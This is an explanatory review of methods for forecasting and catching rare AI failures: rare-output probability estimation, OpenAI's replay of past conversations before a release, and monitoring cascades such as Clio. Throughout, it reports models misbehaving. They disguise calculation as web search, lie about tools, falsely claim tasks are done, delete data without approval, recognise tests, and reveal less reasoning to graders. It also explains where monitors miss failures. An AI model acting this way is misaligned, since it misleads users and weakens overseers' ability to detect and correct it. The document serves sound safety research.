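Each replacement loses information. The Center describes a network whose first layer applies a complicated yes-or-no rule to the input and stores the answer. The next layer applies the same rule to the input again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that keeps only a rough summary after each layer loses the connection between the input and the stored answer, so it treats the two answers as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The Center considers this a fundamental flaw of working layer by layer and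 wants methods that keep track of the whole network at once.

The plan also needs a precise definition of catastrophe, written as a program that examines an action and flags it if it is catastrophic. The Center would start by using a weaker, trusted AI system as the checker, giving it extra time and letting it query the stronger model. If the stronger model can take harmful actions that the checker can never recognise, the estimated probability could be close to zero without showing that the model is safe. Calculating the probability exactly is also infeasible in general, because it would require solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The Center hopes that a rough estimate will be enough, since a model that deliberately causes a catastrophe should do so far more often than one that could only cause one by accident.

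### A contest on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this programme into a task with known answers. The task was to estimate how often a language model, given a random string of tokens, would choose a particular target token next. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable token. The strings came from eight sources, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and each token was drawn independently of the others.

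The researchers first ran about 4.3 billion strings through each model to find the true rates, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One made helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards strings that favoured the target, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

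The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's activations or outputs on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare event. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, then estimated how often the gap would reach zero.

Quadratic logit decomposition, the more ambitious method, splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. This lets it combine the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 samples. Probably none of the real samples would have both parts extreme, but about 43 of the artificial ones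 would.

Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same guess for every target. The random-walk version of importance sampling did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is promising, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. They also hope to train models to lower the estimated risk. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already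 do. Training with an estimate that needs no bad inputs could reduce failures that no search has found.

### A dispute over the scoring

The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their penalty was

truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits a safety test, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer who needed an estimate in practice would not have.

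*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, removes the need for this adjustment. For a true probability T and an estimate E, its penalty is

∫ from T to E of (t − T) / (t + ε)^α dt,

multiplied by T^(α − 2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at any level of rarity. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At 1.5 the two cost about the same, and at 2, with ε removed, the formula is the one that Wu and Hilton used.

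The paper also introduces an estimator that works in stages, like subset simulation, but searches activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, draws many points from it, and moves towards points that produce the target token. Distance from the target is easy to measure here because the model assigns a score to every token.

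With α at 1.5, the new estimator beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. The new scoring does not adjust estimates of zero, so importance sampling probably did best earlier partly because of that adjustment.

When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, with α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition overtook the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. The paper suggests that a developer checking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. I would be wary of relying on this tendency, because the method might not overestimate on a different model.

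The comparison also has weaknesses. If a target's true probability is one in a billion, the 4.3 billion reference strings contain only about four hits, so the rate measured from them is uncertain by about half. The search among activations can also reach combinations of values that no actual text would produce, in which case the estimate includes failures that could never happen.

### Beating sampling on random networks

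*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to the Alignment Research Center's original idea. Its method passes a distribution through a network layer by layer, but keeps more information than a bell curve does by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for example by leaning to one side.

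At each layer, the algorithm calculates how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the activation function. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer) is large enough. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the researchers proved that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

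In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had around 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

The new method's advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers defined an event as an output above a fixed threshold and gave sampling enough computation for 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a typical error of less than 30% at probabilities around one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than every alternative until the probability fell to around one in 57 million.

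These networks were untrained, with random weights. The mathematics depends on this, because random weights keep the distribution of activations close to a bell curve, with small and predictable departures. Training creates structure, and the features that matter for a catastrophe would be part of it. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training begins.

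### The distance to a deployed model

No one has shown that any method based on internal activity can estimate a safety risk in a deployed chatbot. The trained models in these experiments had at most four layers, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32. The failure was always a single token, which a developer could block. A harmful answer can take countless forms over hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. An agent also reacts to websites, files and people outside the neural network.

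Wu and Hilton suggest defining more realistic failures by having another language model judge the output and counting a particular verdict as the rare event. The calculation would then have to cover the judge as well as the model, and any of the judge's mistakes would become part of the estimate.

The inputs are a further obstacle. Strings of independent tokens and bell curves have exact formulas, but no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot, so a developer has only a collection of past requests. Wu and colleagues list both trained networks and real collections of inputs as open problems, and expect that handling a trained network will require a record of how its weights developed during training. Near-miss forecasting needs much less, so a developer who can measure query-level risks can already try it on a full-sized model. The developer can check the method by forecasting the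 worst case in a larger set of queries before relying on it for a deployment.

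## Can replaying real conversations predict a new model's failures?

A company that already runs a chatbot has a record of what people ask it, so it can put the same requests to a new model before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part kept is the prefix.
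2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it flags a reply. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compare the rates.

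If a grader flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test.

### Forecasts for four releases

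The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them and the statistical tests before looking at the outcome. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the replay software and filed a second and final set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

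They preregistered three hypotheses: that replay would predict better than assuming every rate of misbehaviour stays the same, that it would predict better than deliberately difficult prompts, and that no new misbehaviour would appear above a certain rate. The difficult prompts are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI uses them in its launch decisions.

Replay was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right for 12 of 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts for 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Replay's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 without extremism, and to 20 of 27 against 16 of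 27 including the smaller changes.

Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, but much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the predictions gives 0.87. The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

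### The guess that nothing changes

Replay did not beat the guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
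| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The preregistered score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count. For a rare behaviour with true rate r, a forecast of p costs about

r × ln(r/p) + p − r

more than a perfect forecast. Common behaviours therefore dominate the average. Forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low cost more than forecasting calculator hacking 21 times too low.

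Williams and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the guess, and replay has a built-in bias that matters most where rates changed little. Their scores for each category partly support this. Replay did worse than the guess on the nine behaviours whose rates changed by less than 1.5 times, and did better on the other 11, but by only about half the margin.

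But the overall result depends on a few categories. Fabricated facts account for nearly four-fifths of replay's loss on the stable behaviours, and without them replay would have beaten the guess overall. If lying about tools were excluded, replay would have lost by much more. Calculator hacking doesn't fit the explanation, since its rate more than tripled and replay still did far worse than the guess.

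Replay came closer than a guess of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. This comparison favours replay, because it includes only behaviours for which that guess is sure to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

A transcription error in the April filing made replay's result look better by giving GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look worse than it was. With that figure, replay was ahead, though not significantly. The team also found a mistake that had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. Replay still beat the corrected forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this as confirming their hypothesis, because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

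If the bias is stable, a developer can cancel some of it by replaying both models and comparing the results. For harassment, the replayed rate was 3% lower for GPT-5.4 (36.5) than for GPT-5.2 (37.6). Taking 3% off GPT-5.2's actual rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. However, the same adjustment makes the forecast for sexual content worse. OpenAI now compares replays in this way when it forecasts changes.

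### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, so a user could mistake a calculated answer for one the model had looked up. The rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

Nobody was tracking the problem when GPT-5.1 came out. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. This is the best evidence for the audit, because the replay drew out a behaviour that was new to GPT-5.1. But it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers, so it is little evidence of whether the audit can find something rarer.

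The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new misbehaviour. Based on about 700,000 conversations, the researchers conclude that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one success is not enough to establish that.

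The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem almost solved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a replay with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its replay software by then, but after such a large error, a clean replay result still needs confirmation from live traffic.

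### Errors from the environment and from prefixes

A forecast can go wrong because the replay conditions differ from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Once GPT-5.4 had real users, the researchers could separate the two:

- **Environment error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's real rate and its rate when it replays its own users' conversations. The prefixes come from the same source, so the gap reflects the replay conditions.
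- **Prefix error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's rates when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations and when it replays its own. The model and conditions are the same, so the gap reflects the conversations.

The two can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't control what people will ask.

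The prefix error may not stay small, however. The GPT-5 models came out within months of each other and had similar abilities, and the researchers warn against assuming the error would also be small for a model with very different abilities. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this drift. The researchers did not use the most recent conversations available, but they suggest doing so.

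### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used last month have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues have a second language model simulate the tools' responses instead. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error message. Otherwise, it has to work out a plausible response.

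The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picked the one it rated as real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% when it had all of it. A perfect simulation would score 50%. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge, so 49.5% may overstate how realistic it is. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the figure was 42%.

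### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. WildChat, the public collection used in tests of near-miss forecasting, is a possible substitute. It contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset with each of three models. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but would often rank two models wrongly.

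In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although the conversations were two to three years old. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, since these six categories are among the eight in that average. It may come from ratios that become enormous when a behaviour hardly ever appears in a sample. Larger errors for these categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the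 WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for severe misalignment, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal a tendency towards severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults, such as inventing facts, drive both scores, in which case neither ranking would provide much information about rare, severe failures.

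Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Failures that a replay will miss

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a replay of 200,000 messages with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 67,000.

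Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as a remedy. The developer replays more of the conversations where failures seem likely, then reweights the results, as in importance sampling. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and only in the 1% where the model can delete files. Its rate within that group is one in 100,000. In a million replays chosen at random, the developer should expect 0.1 failures. If half of the million come from that group, the developer should expect five.

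The developer has to guess correctly where the failures are. If they all happen in the other 99% of conversations, the skewed sample has only about a 5% chance of including one, half the chance of an ordinary replay. The researchers have not yet tried the remedy, and they concede that it won't help when the old conversations contain nothing that would make the model fail. For example, people don't ask a chatbot to manage a bank account before it can, so reweighting old conversations won't produce such a request.

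Replaying one reply at a time also misses failures that build up as a user responds to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned the rates of known behaviours. Simulated users can cover situations missing from old data, but *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, shows that a common way of training them builds in the old model's behaviour. The results can then become extremely noisy when the new model behaves differently.

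### Use in later releases

OpenAI included experimental estimates from production-like traffic in its safety reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and by July 2026 it was using replay more formally for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other changes, it forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a 30% fall in false claims to have finished a task. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. It reported four changes, but if it ran about 20 tests, chance alone would produce about two.

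To check the replay environment before release, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check can't reveal a problem that only the new model has with the replay environment. The fifth step makes forecasts accountable by comparing them with what happened, but OpenAI couldn't do this fairly for its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its software too much in the meantime.

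Some evidence from real use supports the results for coding agents. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model.

Other developers do related work. In a pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations with its coding agent from before and after a model release, so that the evaluation group METR could compare how people used it. The pilot did not replay the conversations. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which developers score candidate chatbots on a fixed set of conversations and check the scores against later randomised trials. This method measures user engagement instead of safety.

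OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is for behaviour that indicates a broader misaligned plan, but a sample of this size rules out only rates above about one in 18,000.

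Two other results make the improvement harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding every task where either model showed such signs, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The graders also relied on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same document, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be visible without it, but subtler misbehaviour might not be, so some of the fall in flags could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

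## How is unusual behaviour caught in live use?

Replay covers only what people asked an older model, and its forecasts can be badly wrong, as with calculator hacking. Developers therefore also watch a model after release. A monitoring system records what the model does, runs automatic checks on the records and sends a small share of them to people, who decide whether something has gone wrong.

### From the log to the reviewer

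A typical system works in five stages:

1. The service logs each interaction. For a chatbot, the log holds the request, the reply and details such as the language and the model version. For an agent, it also holds every tool call, the tool's response and often the model's written reasoning.
2. A cheap filter scores every interaction. The filter can be a set of rules, such as one that matches delete commands, a small classifier, or a detector that reads the model's internal activity.
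3. A more capable language model grades the interactions that score above a threshold and estimates how severe each problem is.
4. People review the interactions that the grader flags, starting with the most severe.
5. The company acts on confirmed cases, for example by stopping an agent, banning an account or retraining the model. It also keeps the reviewers' verdicts as test cases for the filter and the grader.

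A check can run before an action takes effect or afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but it slows every action, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. A later check can run more slowly and examine a whole session, but by then the harm, such as deleted files, may already be done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, lists both types. Automated monitoring examines records after actions have taken effect, while classifiers block some actions and reviewers check changes to code.

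Responding to unusual behaviour can take longer than detecting it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI where the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 900 more in that time, so a faster detector would have made little difference.

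### Why a random sample misses rare failures

Having people read a random sample of the traffic, without the filter and the grader, works for common problems but not for rare ones. If 10 million interactions contain 10 failures, the chance that a 1% sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Reading the 100,000 sampled interactions at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, reviewers would have to read about 26% of all traffic.

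If a 1% sample happened to include one failure, the result would also be misleading, because it would suggest about 100 failures in the full traffic, ten times the true number.

### A cheap filter and a costly grader

The filter and the grader form a cascade, in which each stage examines only what the previous one passed on. Suppose the filter passes on 1% of the same 10 million interactions, including 90% of the failures, and the grader catches 95% of the failures it receives but wrongly flags 1% of the normal interactions.

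| Stage | Interactions left | Failures among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| After the filter | 100,000 | 9 |
| After the grader | about 1,010 | about 8.5 |

About one alarm in 118 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, one reviewer could check them all in about four working weeks. Running the grader on all the traffic would catch 9.5 failures instead of 8.5, but it would require 100 times as much grading and produce about 100,000 false alarms. The cascade can't recover a failure that the filter has dropped, however good the grader is. Designers can lower the filter's threshold so that it drops fewer failures, but this requires more grading.

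The calculation assumes that the filter and the grader make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. The normal interactions that pass the filter are those that look most like failures, such as a novelist's question about poisons, and the grader is also most likely to flag these wrongly. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic might wrongly flag 10% of filtered traffic. That would produce 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and only about one alarm in 1,170 would be real.

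Shared blind spots weaken the obvious remedy for missed failures, which is to run a second filter alongside the existing one. Two filters that each miss 10% of failures independently would together miss only 1%. But if their developers trained them on the same examples, they may miss the same failures, and the combined miss rate would stay near 10%. Blind spots shared by the filter and the grader don't reduce the 8.5, because a failure that the filter drops is lost whether or not the grader would have caught it.

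The failures may also be alike. If all ten come from a single fault, the cascade may catch nearly all of them or none.

The filter's 90% detection rate is also hard to verify, because only one failure remains among the 9.9 million interactions it did not flag. Teams therefore have to measure the rate on past or planted failures, which may be easier to catch than new ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large cascade used to search for cases in which the company's models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic ran it on stored transcripts from tests, training and similar work, not on live traffic. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The cascade found the four incidents that Anthropic already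 knew about and no others of similar severity.

The cascade found all four incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A cascade that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually similar. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, so a better grader would not have caught the fourth.

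### Behaviour that nobody has listed

A grader needs a description of what to look for. A grader that checks for dangerous medical advice won't flag an account that uses an agent to click on advertisements for money. To find problems nobody has described, companies group or summarise large numbers of conversations and look for patterns.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this without having staff read the conversations. Clio works as follows:

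1. A language model describes each conversation in a few ways, for example by stating the task the user wanted done.
2. Clio turns each description into a vector and groups similar ones with k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns every vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
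4. Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings.
5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or the scores of existing safety classifiers.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio gives a fair picture of common uses, but weaker evidence about rare ones, because Clio could merge a small group of strange chats into a larger cluster without lowering the score much.

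Clio has nevertheless revealed misuse that checks on single conversations had missed. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines, and banned them. A request for such text looks ordinary by itself, so the abuse became visible only when many similar requests appeared together. Anthropic's analysts also compare clusters with classifier scores. A cluster with a worrying summary and low scores suggests that a classifier is missing misuse, while a harmless cluster with high scores suggests false alarms.

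### Summaries of summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes an Anthropic method that usually examines one user at a time. Anthropic developed it for the 2024 launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A single click on a website button doesn't reveal whether it is part of a software test or a fraud against advertisers.

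A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world outcome. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. The model uses them to write a report on the user's overall activity, assigns the activity to a harm tier, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. It works from descriptions and examples of known harms, but is also instructed to flag anything clearly harmful that the descriptions don't cover. A reviewer reads the report and, if it looks worrying, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

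The open-ended instruction helped the system flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list of harms did not explicitly include.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. A missing detail matters most when it is the only sign of harm, and these percentages don't show how often that happens. Sumers and colleagues call the user-level reports highly reliable but give no detection rate. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam. Serious misuse may have been rare, or the system may have missed some of it.

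### Anomalies in agents' logs

Engineers have long searched software logs for signs of faults. The review *LLM4Log* (2026) reports that methods using language models for this commonly split a log into sessions or time windows, convert each one into a vector or another compact form, and compute an anomaly score. These methods usually flag unusual events that have already happened and don't predict whether a breakdown will follow.

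An agent's log is hard to judge because a task can have many good solutions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents vary the order of their actions from run to run, so an unusual order is weak evidence of a fault.

*TrajAD* (2026) tries to identify the step at which a run goes wrong, so that the system can halt the agent before the next one. Each step consists of a thought, an action and the observed result. The researchers created faulty runs by altering good ones and then having them completed, and mixed these with normal runs to form a benchmark called TrajBench. General-purpose language models struggled to recognise the faulty runs, while a detector trained for the task was better at both recognising them and locating the fault.

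*Trajectory Guard* (2026) concentrates on speed. It describes a small neural network that checks an agent's run in 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for a language model acting as judge. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of anomalies detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

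The small network scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on artificial benchmarks, and language model judges scored up to 0.95. *Trajectory Guard* describes the judges as too slow for real-time use. That seems too strong for agents whose steps take several seconds each, since an extra half second would hardly matter.

The two papers give different impressions of general-purpose models, perhaps because their benchmarks contain different anomalies. Both use anomalies created by researchers, and it is unclear how closely these resemble the faults of agents in real use.

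F1 scores also fall sharply when anomalies are rare. A detector that catches 94% of anomalies and wrongly flags 6% of normal runs has an F1 of 0.94 on a benchmark where half the runs are anomalous. If one live run in 10,000 is anomalous, the same detector has an F1 of about 0.003, because almost all its alarms are false.

### User reports and sudden changes

Users sometimes notice failures that every automatic check has missed. Their complaints cost little to collect and come with a description from someone who knows what they wanted. But if only one affected user in 100 complains, ten failures have about a 10% chance of producing at least one complaint, about the same as the chance of catching one with the 1% random sample. Users are probably more likely to report severe failures than minor ones.

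Users can't report problems they don't notice, such as when the system calculates a number and they think it came from the web. Those who asked for harmful help and got it have a reason not to report it. Complaints are therefore most useful for catching visible failures that hurt the user, such as a deleted file or a wrong refund.

A monitoring system can also raise an alarm when the number of flags suddenly changes in one slice of traffic. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a grader flags 1% of them, or 10,000. Chance typically moves that total by about 100. One slice, refund requests in Portuguese, contains 2,000 requests and normally gets 20 flags, give or take 4.5. If an update raises this to 60, the extra 40 flags are within the usual variation of the service's total, but they are about nine times the usual variation of the slice.

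The alarm works even if most flags are mistaken, as long as the grader's false alarm rate stays steady. It cannot detect isolated failures, because a single extra flag is well within normal variation.

When a team watches many slices, some will look bad by chance. A team that checks 5,000 slices a day and alerts at three standard deviations should expect about seven false alarms daily, and more if the slices are small. It can set a higher threshold or wait to see whether the change lasts a second day, but waiting leaves a real fault in place for longer.

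Analysts also have to choose the slices. Language, country and model version are easy to record, but a new fault may be unrelated to any of them. Analysts can instead use clusters such as Clio's to look for topics that are growing unusually fast. Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected problems when it launches new features and before major world events.

### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and monitoring requires a machine or a person to read some of it. Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarises the remaining clusters has the same instructions as the first. Another model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details.

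An audit based on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. But if each cluster had to contain at least 50 conversations, as in an example from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), there were at most 100 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 100 clusters rules out only leak rates above about 3%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text, so they rely on tests. *CLIOPATRA* investigates how someone might extract private information from summaries like Clio's despite their privacy protections.

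Clio can reveal a new pattern of use but not a one-off disaster, because it discards small clusters to protect privacy. Those clusters contain the cases that matter for tail failures. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, a run on 100,000 conversations can't show any behaviour rarer than one in 2,000 as its own cluster. Ten similar failures would be too few even if Clio processed all 10 million interactions.

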